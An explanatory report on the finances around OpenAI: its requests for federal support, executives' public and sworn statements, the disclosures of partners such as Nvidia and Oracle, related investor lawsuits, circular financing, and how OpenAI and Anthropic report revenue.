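Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent the letter on October 27 to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Much of it concerned electricity. Lehane (2025) wanted the United States to add 100 gigawatts of energy capacity a year, about twice what it added in 2024, and asked for tax credits, loans and loan guarantees to help build up the industries involved.

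Nine days later, Friar spoke at a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference. According to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop”* (2025), she was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments for financing. Asked whether she meant a subsidy, she spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". The interviewer asked, "So some federal backstop for chip investment?" Friar replied, "Exactly." She also said there was nothing to announce and nothing going on "right now".

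A government that backstops a loan promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't. Lenders then charge less interest and, as Friar pointed out, lend a larger share of what the asset is worth. If lenders will finance 60% of a $10 billion chip purchase, the company has to find $4 billion itself. If a guarantee persuades them to finance 90%, it has to find only $1 billion. Chips lose value as better ones come out, so if the company fails, its chips may sell for much less than it still owes. Taxpayers would then cover the difference.

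Late that night Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. On November 6 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for the industry. Within hours, Altman turned down guarantees for OpenAI's data centers in a post on X, writing, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail." According to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025), he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States with the government but had not formally applied for any financing.

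### What OpenAI asked for in October

| Support requested in the letter | For whom or what | Would it reach OpenAI's data centers? |
|---|---|---|
| A wider Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a federal tax credit for chip manufacturing | The chip supply chain, grid components, AI servers and AI data centers | Yes |
| Grants, cost-sharing, loans or loan guarantees | Manufacturers, especially of metals, chip inputs and grid equipment such as transformers | Only indirectly, through cheaper or faster supplies |
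| Financing from existing federal programs | Transmission lines | Only indirectly |
| A national reserve of raw materials | Copper, aluminum, rare earths and raw materials for chips | Only indirectly |
| "Classified Stargate", a partnership of private investors and the government | Secure data centers for government AI | Possibly, if OpenAI took part |

The letter therefore doesn't contradict what Altman said about data centers. Lehane requested loan guarantees for manufacturers and a tax credit for data centers in separate paragraphs, and never combined them. A quick reader could easily have confused the two requests, since Lehane wrote of "de-risking" in both.

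Other statements are harder to reconcile. "Chip investment" could mean either making chips or buying them, but Friar was probably talking about buying them. She was explaining how to borrow against an asset, and Reuters understood her to mean the chips that would go into OpenAI's data centers. If so, she had expressed a wish for the kind of guarantee that Altman said OpenAI did not want.

Altman also called chip factories "the one area" in which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees, according to *Sam Altman says he doesn’t want the government to bail out OpenAI*. But ten days earlier, Lehane had recommended loan guarantees for makers of metals and electrical transformers too. Altman may have meant conversations about particular projects rather than general policy advice, but he did not say so.

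OpenAI had used the word "backstop" before Friar did. In a policy blueprint from November 2024, OpenAI (2024) called for "government backstops for high-value AI public works", such as energy projects whose output the government would commit to buy. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to use tax credits, loans and other measures to support companies "building AI infrastructure", a description that fits OpenAI itself. The passage that critics quote from the March submission mentions loans, not guarantees, so it does not flatly contradict Altman's post. It does suggest that OpenAI had been more open to federal credit for AI infrastructure than the post implied.

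The dispute then turned to the tax credit. DZRH News' *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (2025) reported that Altman defended the request on November 7, writing that the credit was "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI". He was right that the two work differently. A guarantee costs the government money only if the borrower defaults, whereas a tax credit costs it money even if the project succeeds but does not commit it to rescuing anyone.

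A tax credit is not necessarily cheaper for taxpayers than a loan guarantee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) put the credit's rate at 35%. Lehane had written that the sites announced under Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and SoftBank, would bring more than $400 billion of investment over three years. If all of that had qualified, the credit would have been worth about $140 billion. This is an upper limit, and much of the money would have gone to the partners that own the buildings and equipment. But someone who heard only that OpenAI wanted no guarantees would not have known it was seeking such a subsidy. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements* (2025) similarly concluded that OpenAI was not asking Washington to underwrite its data centers but was lobbying for subsidies that could benefit it.

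### How OpenAI corrected itself

Friar corrected herself within hours and under her own name, faster than most corporate corrections, but she corrected very little. "I used the word 'backstop' and it muddied the point," she wrote, adding that the full clip showed her arguing that government and industry both had to build industrial capacity. In the interview she had also said "guarantee", described how it would affect borrowing costs and confirmed the interviewer's summary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'* compared the post with the recording and found that industrial capacity had been a minor part of her answer.

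Altman's post was more useful because he distinguished data centers from chip factories and disclosed that there had been talks about the factories. He treated the rest as a misunderstanding. Telecomlive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy* reports that he later referred readers to OpenAI's "public submission" for its views, so the company evidently stood by the letter.

Both executives posted on their own social media accounts, where they did not have to answer follow-up questions. They never explained whether OpenAI had considered a guarantee for its chip purchases and dropped the idea, or whether its finance chief had come up with the idea on stage. They also did not say which officials had discussed chip factories with OpenAI, or when.

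### Senator Warren's questions

On November 18, 2025, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Sacks and Kratsios to get those details (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She asked what help they planned to give AI companies, whether anyone in the White House had met with OpenAI about a backstop, and who attended any such meeting. She requested answers by December 1.

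Warren overstated her case in places. She wrote that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government finance essential industries, and that these "could prop up its risky investments in commercial data centers". But Lehane had named the act as a source of money for materials and grid equipment. Warren also suspected that OpenAI was deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to rescue it. Lehane's letter and Friar's remark are weak evidence of such a plan, and Altman had denied it.

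The White House did not reply, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). Warren then wrote to Altman on January 28, 2026. She noted that he had turned down guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but had not rejected federal loans and guarantees for the AI industry as a whole (Warren, 2026). She asked whether OpenAI stood by everything in the October letter, whether its request for a tax credit on "AI server production" included the chips in data centers, and what it had said to officials about guarantees. She set a deadline of February 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer.

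### The law on false statements to the government

Friar's conference answer could not have broken the federal law against lying to the government, even if she had known it was wrong. That law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. It covers unsworn statements, whether made in a letter or in an interview with an investigator. A statement is material under this law if it is capable of influencing an official decision, which is a different test from the one in securities law.

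An answer to a journalist on a stage or a podcast is not submitted to an agency, a court or a committee, so it is not part of any matter before them, even if officials watch it and act on it. Lehane sent the October letter to a federal office that was gathering advice on policy, so section 1001 would apply if he had knowingly invented a fact in it, such as the planned capacity of the Stargate sites. There is no sign that he did. His requests and recommendations could not be false in this sense, because they were not claims of fact. An application for a loan guarantee would have contained many more factual claims, about revenue, debts and contracts, which is one reason Altman's statement that OpenAI had not applied matters legally.

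The statute applies more narrowly to statements made to Congress. Apart from administrative matters such as payments and required filings, it covers only investigations and reviews that a committee or another body of Congress has authorized. A letter from one senator in the minority, such as Warren's, probably doesn't qualify, so a false reply from OpenAI might not have been a crime. OpenAI was also free to ignore her questions.

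Under 18 U.S.C. 1621, a witness commits perjury by willfully stating under oath, on a material matter, something the witness does not believe to be true. Both crimes normally carry up to five years in prison.

A misleading answer is not perjury if it is literally true. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer in a bankruptcy hearing whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer truthfully answered that his company had once had one, but did not mention that he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction, holding that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and pressed the question. Investors can sue over a half-truth under Rule 10b-5, so in this respect the law is stricter about what executives tell investors than about what they tell Congress under oath.

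### Altman's testimony that he had no equity

Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised the idea of Altman running a future AI regulator, and Altman said he loved his current job. Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he did not, that he was paid enough for health insurance, and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." The exchange appears in AIChief's *Sam Altman*.

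Altman did have indirect interests in OpenAI. One, through a fund of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, was publicly known. Another, through a fund of the venture capital firm Sequoia, became known only when he mentioned it in an interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, after he had sold it, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman's OpenAI Equity Through Sequoia*.

The omission came up again on May 12, 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accused Altman of keeping his Y Combinator interest from the Senate. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Altman confirmed the interest. He conceded that he had not mentioned it to the senators, but said people understood what it meant to be a passive owner of many venture funds. Molo asked whether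 he had taken Kennedy for "a very sophisticated investor". Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that Altman's lawyers later complained in a court filing of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations".

Altman was under oath, and a prosecutor could argue that his answer was material because a witness's financial stake affects how much weight senators give his advice on regulating his own industry. Proving the answer false would be much harder. An investor in a venture fund owns a share of the fund, and the fund owns the shares in the company, so Altman's statement was true in the ordinary business sense. Unlike the producer in *Bronston*, who dodged a question, Altman volunteered a flat denial, and a prosecutor might argue that Kennedy would have taken "no equity" to mean no financial interest at all. The prosecutor would then have to show that Altman also understood the words that way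 and knew they were untrue. The public record of the Y Combinator stake helps Altman on this point. The Sequoia stake helps him less, if he still held it in 2023, although a person with money in many funds may not keep track of what each one owns.

A criminal case over Altman's 2023 testimony looks weak, but his answer to the senator was incomplete, and one more sentence about the funds would have fixed it. As far as the record shows, he has never publicly corrected the testimony. He gave his fullest account of it only three years later, when an opposing lawyer questioned him under oath.

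### Official follow-up in 2026

Congress and state officials looked into Altman's finances, but not the loan guarantees. On May 8, 2026, four days before Altman took the stand, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to him about conflicts of interest. Comer cited reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had put $375 million of his own money. Comer requested a briefing and documents going back to 2015, both by May 22, but did not mention the 2023 testimony. Because he wrote as chairman about a committee investigation, section 1001 would cover OpenAI's reply.

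According to a document shown at the trial, Altman held stakes worth more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, including $1.7 billion in Helion (The Star, *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies*, 2026). Altman told the court that he had disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside from decisions where appropriate (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). State attorneys general asked the SEC that week to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before the company's expected listing.

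In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and called for the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that the Democrats, as the minority, could not arrange the testimony without the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. He had repeatedly told reporters that there was no evidence of anyone diverting Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls. At the hearing he acknowledged that smuggling was taking place, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Asked whether he had lied in a Bloomberg interview two months earlier, he said he had not, and that he believed Megaspeed, a large customer in Singapore, had not diverted chips. The perjury statute did not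 apply to the interview itself, but it did apply to his defense of the interview under oath.

Warren said afterwards that Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would ask the committee to refer him to the Justice Department. Huang maintains that his statements were truthful. Because his testimony was about what he believed, a prosecutor would need evidence that he believed otherwise. A referral is only a request, and the department has repeatedly said it is not investigating Nvidia, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026).

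Warren will probably chair the committee once Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. She could then repeat her questions to OpenAI about loan guarantees in a committee investigation, and the committee could subpoena the company if it did not answer.

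## What Nvidia, Oracle and other listed partners disclosed about AI deals

OpenAI does not have to publish its contracts, but many of the companies it deals with have to report to their shareholders. Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and CoreWeave are all listed, so when one of them promises OpenAI money or expects money from it, some information about the deal usually appears in a quarterly report. These filings are among the best public evidence of what OpenAI has agreed to, but they are incomplete because each company reports what matters to its own investors and may not name OpenAI.

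The filings tend to be more cautious than the announcements. A listed company's chief executive and finance chief have to certify each quarterly report, and naming specific risks helps the company qualify for the legal safe harbor for forecasts.

### Nvidia's letter of intent

In a press release on September 22, 2025, Nvidia announced a letter of intent with OpenAI for 10 gigawatts of AI data centers, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia wrote that it "intends to invest up to $100 billion" as each gigawatt came into use, or up to $10 billion per gigawatt if split evenly. If a gigawatt of AI data center costs $50 billion or more, as Parekh estimates, Nvidia's investment would have covered at most a fifth of the cost.

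The release was worded accurately, and a careful reader could tell that Nvidia had not bound itself to pay. But Huang and Altman had appeared together to announce the plan, and much of the coverage treated it as final.

Nvidia gave a more pointed warning on November 19, in the risk section of its next quarterly report. "There is no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements" on the OpenAI opportunity, it wrote, according to Newsio (2025). It also gave no assurance that an investment would go through on the expected terms. Two weeks later, an interviewer at an investor conference asked Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, how much of the 10 gigawatts was locked in. "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement," she replied, according to Fortune (2025).

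The $100 billion plan faded in early 2026. On January 31 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia would join OpenAI's new funding round with what might be its largest investment ever (Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026)). A day later he said of the $100 billion, "It was never a commitment." He said OpenAI had "invited us to invest up to $100 billion" and that Nvidia would invest one step at a time (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026)). Nvidia eventually bought $30 billion of OpenAI shares. Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026) reported that Huang resigned in November 2026 and Kress became interim chief executive.

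Huang was right that Nvidia had made no commitment. His remark about an invitation is harder to reconcile with the press release, in which Nvidia stated its own intention. But there is no sign that Nvidia was insincere in September, so its change of mind does not make the release false. A shareholder suing over the announcement would also have to overcome the release's wording, which expressed an intention rather than a commitment.

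Nvidia chose when to announce the $100 billion plan, but investors did not get the fuller warning until a scheduled report eight weeks later. No rule required Nvidia to give the warning sooner, because the duty to report important new contracts within days does not cover a non-binding letter.

### A guarantee for OpenAI's rent

In August 2026 Nvidia made OpenAI a binding promise to guarantee part of what OpenAI will owe for the data center site in Pike County, Ohio. The press had reported a larger number for this deal too. The parties had discussed a guarantee of as much as $250 billion before Nvidia cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*.

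Nvidia (2026) disclosed the terms in its quarterly report, filed on August 26, in far more detail than OpenAI has published about the site. The $105 billion is a cap on guarantees that cover leases for about 4.25 gigawatts. The developer, SB Energy, will build this capacity in nine phases, with the first due in Nvidia's fiscal year 2029. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, and the amount is expected to shrink over the lease's 20 years. Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults in certain ways, and then only defined parts of the rent and power bills. The guarantees end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return for the guarantees, the site will use Nvidia's equipment almost exclusively. Nvidia may also choose to back another 3.8 gigawatts, which would bring the total to the 8 gigawatts reported in headlines.

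This is much the same kind of support that Friar had described on stage nine months earlier, except that it comes from a supplier instead of the government. Nvidia warns in the filing that it may have to take over the leases or find another tenant if OpenAI defaults, and that it may not find one on acceptable terms. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but may be unable to do so after defaulting on its rent. By October 25 Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees, whose combined ceiling had reached $118 billion (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026)).

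### Oracle's $455 billion of future revenue

Oracle first disclosed its contract with OpenAI as part of a total, without naming the customer. In its results of September 9, 2025, Oracle (2025) reported that its remaining performance obligations had risen 359% in a year to $455 billion.

Remaining performance obligations are contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. If a customer signs up for five years of cloud service at $10 million a year, the supplier's obligations rise by $50 million on the day of signing. After one year, the supplier has earned $10 million and $40 million remains. The figure shows future business that current sales do not reflect.

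Oracle's shares rose 36% the next day, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that most of the new business came from a single OpenAI contract worth $300 billion over about five years. Oracle's later figures are consistent with that report. In June 2026 it said its obligations had grown 363% in a year to $638 billion, which means they were about $138 billion at the end of May 2025. They grew by about $317 billion in the quarter before the September announcement. If the September total included the whole OpenAI contract, OpenAI accounted for about two thirds of it.

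Investors could infer something from the number about how firm the contract was. Accounting rules generally exclude a contract from this figure to the extent that the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, and they exclude optional purchases altogether. So OpenAI probably cannot cancel most of the Oracle deal for free, although neither company has published what cancelling would cost. The likely penalty weakens Gerstner's argument, at least for this deal, that OpenAI could simply spread its spending over a longer period if growth slowed.

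The $455 billion figure did not show whether the customer could pay. A supplier must judge that payment is probable before it counts a contract, but it does not have to disclose how it reached that judgment. Spread evenly over five years, OpenAI's contract comes to $60 billion a year, almost three times the company's revenue run rate at the end of 2025.

A single total doesn't show when the revenue will come in either. Companies have to explain when they expect to earn it, but they can do so in broad bands of years. Oracle's total revenue that quarter was $14.9 billion, or about $60 billion a year. One contract was supposed to bring in as much each year as Oracle's entire existing business, from data centers that Oracle mostly still had to obtain. A year later, Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion of obligations and quarterly revenue of $19.3 billion. Revenue had grown 30%, which is fast for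 a company of its size, but most of the promised revenue was still years away.

The most expensive omission was debt. Oracle has to spend heavily on data centers and chips before it can bill OpenAI for using them. For the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, Oracle reported operating cash flow of $32.0 billion and free cash flow, which is what remains after capital spending, of minus $23.7 billion. So it spent nearly $56 billion on capital projects that year and had to cover the shortfall from other sources.

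In March 2026, Oracle reported $553 billion of obligations. It said that most of the latest $29 billion increase came from AI contracts for which it did not expect to raise extra money, because customers would either pay in advance for the chips or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle (Oracle, 2026). That increase was only about a twentieth of the total, and Oracle's statement did not cover the contract that had caused the earlier jump.

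Microsoft was more direct, telling investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion of comparable obligations. Shareholders could work out from this that roughly $280 billion of Microsoft's expected revenue depended on OpenAI.

### The Oracle bondholders' suit

Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds on September 25, 2025, about two weeks after it announced the $455 billion. According to the bondholders, as reported in Insurance Journal (2026), it returned to the capital markets seven weeks later for $38 billion of loans to fund data centers in Texas and Wisconsin for the OpenAI contract. New debt can hurt existing bondholders because more lenders then rely on the same income. The bondholders say their bonds lost value and began to trade like the debt of companies with lower credit ratings.

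The Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued Oracle on January 14, 2026, claiming that the company had not told bond buyers it needed a "significant amount of additional debt", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Is Sued Over Disclosures Tied to 2025 Bond Offering* (2026). According to *Securities Class Action Against Oracle, Major US Banks*, a statement by the plan's law firm, Scott+Scott, the case is in the Supreme Court of the State of New York, which is a trial court despite its name. Investors can bring claims under the Securities Act of 1933 in state or federal court.

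Much of the complaint concerns the statement in the offering documents that Oracle "may" need to borrow more. The bondholders argue that this was false and misleading because Oracle already planned to. They want damages from Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, its former chief executive Safra Catz, its chief accounting officer and 16 banks that underwrote the sale, and they call all of them strictly liable, according to *Oracle sued by bondholders over losses tied to AI buildout* (Stempel, 2026). Under Section 11 of the Act, strict liability applies only to Oracle, because the individuals and banks can plead reasonable care. The bondholders have an advantage over many shareholders because bonds are easier to trace to a particular offering.

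Courts have accepted similar arguments about "may". In *In re Facebook* (2023), a federal appeals court in California let investors sue over a filing that described the misuse of user data as a risk when, they alleged, Facebook knew it had already happened. Oracle's case is less clear because the new borrowing still lay in the future on September 25. Much probably depends on how far the plans had advanced by then, and it helps the bondholders that loans of $38 billion take time to arrange.

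Oracle declined to comment on the suit. It could reasonably argue that buyers already knew the important facts. Oracle had just announced hundreds of billions of dollars of new contracts, newspapers had named OpenAI as the main customer, and Oracle would clearly have to build or lease a great deal of capacity. But bond buyers also want to know how much a company will borrow and how soon, and they couldn't learn either from the word "may". In February 2026, after the suit began, Oracle gave the kind of information bond buyers could have used in September, when it said it would raise up to $50 billion of debt and equity and did not expect to issue any more bonds than that during the year.

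### The CoreWeave shareholders' suit

CoreWeave buys Nvidia chips, installs them in data centers that it often leases from others, and rents out the computing power. OpenAI is one of its customers. CoreWeave went public in March 2025, and its shares rose nearly 350% before falling sharply late in the year. On January 12, 2026, investor Raymond Masaitis filed a proposed class action in the federal district court in New Jersey, alleging that the company had promised more capacity than it could deliver (Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026)).

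The claims in *Masaitis v. CoreWeave* fall under Sections 10(b) and 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, according to BFA Law, which represents investors. Section 10(b) is the statute behind Rule 10b-5, and Section 20(a) extends liability to the people who control a company. Masaitis alleges that CoreWeave overstated its ability to meet demand and understated the risk of depending on one outside data center supplier.

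The complaint links the alleged misstatements to three falls in CoreWeave's share price. The first, of 6%, came on October 30, 2025, when shareholders of Core Scientific, a data center company that CoreWeave had agreed to buy, did not approve the deal. The second followed CoreWeave's results of November 10, when it lowered its revenue forecast and, according to the law firm Kessler Topaz, blamed a delay at one data center. Investors then learned that the delay involved a data center provider that owned several sites, and the shares fell 16%. They fell another 4% on December 15, when the *Wall Street Journal* identified the provider as Core Scientific. The newspaper reported that a cluster in Denton, Texas, that CoreWeave intended for OpenAI would be several months late because of bad weather, and that changes to the plans would delay other sites.

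The number of late sites is a present fact rather than a forecast, which helps Masaitis. But unlike the Oracle bondholders, he must also show scienter. His most important allegation, as summarized by Robbins Geller, is therefore that Core Scientific began warning of delays nine months before CoreWeave lowered its forecast. Masaitis has a serious case if CoreWeave's executives received those warnings and kept promising the capacity on schedule, but a weak one if the warnings were the routine notices that builders send when a schedule slips by a few weeks.

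All three summaries come from law firms that represent investors and were looking for clients, so they present the allegations at their most damaging. CoreWeave can argue that it warned investors about its dependence on outside builders, and that the safe harbor protects its capacity and revenue forecasts because the company was already listed. No ruling on the merits of this case or the bondholders' case appears to have been reported.

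Both suits grew out of deals to serve OpenAI, but OpenAI is not a defendant in either. If the cases survive the companies' motions to dismiss, the investors can demand internal documents, which might make some terms of OpenAI's contracts public.

### Circular financing

Analysts call it circular financing when a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. The practice is legal and fairly common. Carmakers, for instance, lend customers the money to buy their cars.

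Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chipmaker's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make, in line with Nvidia's gross margin of 75%. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns $10 billion of the developer's shares. It has $2.5 billion less cash than when it started, because the $10 billion it received was its own money and it spent $2.5 billion making the chips. If the developer builds a profitable business, the shares become valuable and the developer pays for later orders with money from its own customers. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses a customer and writes off $10 billion of shares, which turns the $7.5 billion profit into a $2.5 billion loss.

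Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia. The same dollar can therefore count toward OpenAI's funding round, Oracle's contract and Nvidia's sales, even if each company reports its own part correctly. Investors who add up the three announcements will overestimate how much money has come in from outside the three companies.

Nvidia's support for its customers and partners goes well beyond buying their shares, as its August 2026 report makes clear.

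| Arrangement | Size | What happens to Nvidia if AI demand disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in other companies, including AI developers | $99 billion held, with another $25 billion promised | The shares lose value |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's leases in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | It may have to pay part of the rent and power bills, or take over the leases |
| Guarantees for cloud companies' data center leases | Up to $3.5 billion | It may have to cover rent that the cloud companies cannot pay |
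| Agreements to rent computing from cloud companies that buy its equipment | $36 billion | It pays for capacity that nobody else wants |
| Data center leases that it expects to pass on to others | $20 billion | It may keep the leases longer than planned |

Nvidia says it makes these deals because AI developers and smaller cloud companies have plenty of demand but lack the credit ratings to finance large sites by themselves. Its own investments probably pay for only a minority of its sales. In the first half of its fiscal year 2027, it spent $42.4 billion on shares, less than a quarter of its $177.8 billion in revenue, and probably not all of that money came back as orders. Gains on shares also made up about 17% of its pretax profit in those six months, so a fall in the value of AI companies would directly reduce Nvidia's profit, and probably its sales as well.

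The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported, and warned that this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. For example, if OpenAI ran short of money, the landlord in Ohio would turn to Nvidia under the guarantee while Nvidia was also losing orders from OpenAI.

### What companies must say about their largest customers

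Investors could judge these risks better if they knew how much each supplier depended on OpenAI. If a single customer provides 10% or more of a listed company's revenue, American accounting rules require the company to disclose that fact and the amount, but not the customer's name. The SEC used to require the name if losing the customer would seriously harm the business. In 2020 it replaced that requirement with a more general duty to describe material dependence on certain customers.

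The 10% rule works badly for AI because it is based on who pays the supplier, and AI developers get much of their computing through other companies. Nvidia reported that one direct customer accounted for 16% of revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Its direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for others, so the percentage may not show who ended up using the chips. Nvidia also estimates that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed "a meaningful amount" of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and the same report names OpenAI as the tenant in Ohio, but Nvidia doesn't name the company behind the revenue or give a figure.

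Nvidia has been more direct when the news was good. In August 2026, while welcoming the growing number of AI developers, Nvidia (2026) said that a year earlier "one lab alone was driving the buildout". If that was literally true, Nvidia's shareholders were relying on a single private company in 2025 more than they could have known from the customer percentages.

Investors have been suing Nvidia since 2018 over a similar question. They allege that in 2017 and 2018 it misled them about how much of the demand for its graphics chips came from cryptocurrency miners, whose purchases could fall quickly. The trial judge dismissed the suit in 2021, and an appeals court revived part of it in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal, then dropped the case in December 2024 without deciding it. In March 2026 the trial judge allowed the investors to proceed as a class. Nvidia considers a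 loss possible but not probable, and has set aside no money for one.

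## How OpenAI and Anthropic reported their revenue

While OpenAI and Anthropic were private, they did not have to report their revenue every quarter under standard accounting rules, as Nvidia and Oracle do. The public learned about the two AI companies' sales mostly from funding announcements and leaks. These usually gave run-rate revenue, which is easy to mistake for a year's sales. In March 2026, critics noticed that Anthropic's run rates looked too high to fit the total revenue its finance chief had sworn to in court. In the fall, two reports of OpenAI's run rate, published nine days apart, differed by about $20 billion.

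### Run-rate revenue

A run rate scales up the sales of a recent short period to a full year. OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13 to cover 52 weeks, The Information reported. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies a month of subscriptions by 12, and adds the results, according to a Reuters Breakingviews column that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted. A company with $1 billion of usage sales in 28 days and $200 million of monthly subscriptions would have a run rate of $15.4 billion under Anthropic's formula.

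For a growing company, a run rate is higher than the past year's revenue. Suppose a company sells $100 million in January and its sales grow by 20% a month. In December it sells about $743 million, so it could correctly report either a run rate of $8.9 billion or revenue of just under $4 billion for the whole year.

A run rate assumes only that the latest sales will repeat, but many people also hear it as a forecast of the next twelve months. Sales are more likely to repeat when they come from subscriptions than from usage, which customers can cut at any time. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of its revenue came without a long-term commitment from the customer. A single unusual month can also distort the figure. In May 2026 an AI consultant told Axios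 that one client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month after forgetting to set limits for its employees. Willison (2026) pointed out that this spending, multiplied by 12, would add $6 billion to the run rate.

### Gross and net revenue

The two companies annualize their sales in similar ways, but they count some sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and a $20 cost. OpenAI, on certain partner sales, would record only the $80 it receives. The developer keeps $80 either way, but recording the full $100 (gross reporting) makes the business look larger, while recording $80 (net reporting) makes its profit margin look higher. Anthropic counts the partners' share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO,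 Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

Both methods comply with generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard American rules, as Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Under those rules, a company that controls the service before the customer receives it is the "principal" and records the full price. A company that only arranges for someone else to provide the service is an "agent" and records its fee. A shop that buys shoes and resells them is a principal, while a website that takes a commission on hotel bookings is usually an agent. To decide who controls the service, accountants look at who is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer was promised, who loses money if it goes unsold, and who sets the price.

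These questions can be hard to answer for an AI model sold through a cloud. The cloud provider may bill the customer and supply the computers, while the developer made the model and is responsible for how it works. Anthropic considers itself the principal and treats the clouds as distribution channels. Microsoft had a stronger claim to be the principal when it sold OpenAI's models to its own Azure customers, because it ran that service itself. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company after a listing, so Anthropic's reasoning should eventually become public.

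The difference appears too small to change which company had the higher run rate. In the summer of 2026, reports put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net reporting would lower its figure by about 6% to 10%, or $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion. Anthropic would still have been about $19 billion to $21 billion ahead. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with that estimate. Franzen gives $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026, or 19% of revenue, and the partners' share is only part of that.

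### Anthropic's "$5 billion to date"

In March 2026 Anthropic sued the federal government in San Francisco because the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*). On March 9 its executives filed declarations saying the label could cost Anthropic several billion dollars of revenue that year, Babu and Thomas reported for Reuters. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, swore that Anthropic had earned revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date" since it began selling its products, to show how much business was at stake.

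Six days earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) had put the run rate above $19 billion, up from about $14 billion a few weeks before. Ed Zitron, whose newsletter is highly critical of the AI industry, thought the sworn total and the run rates could not both be right.

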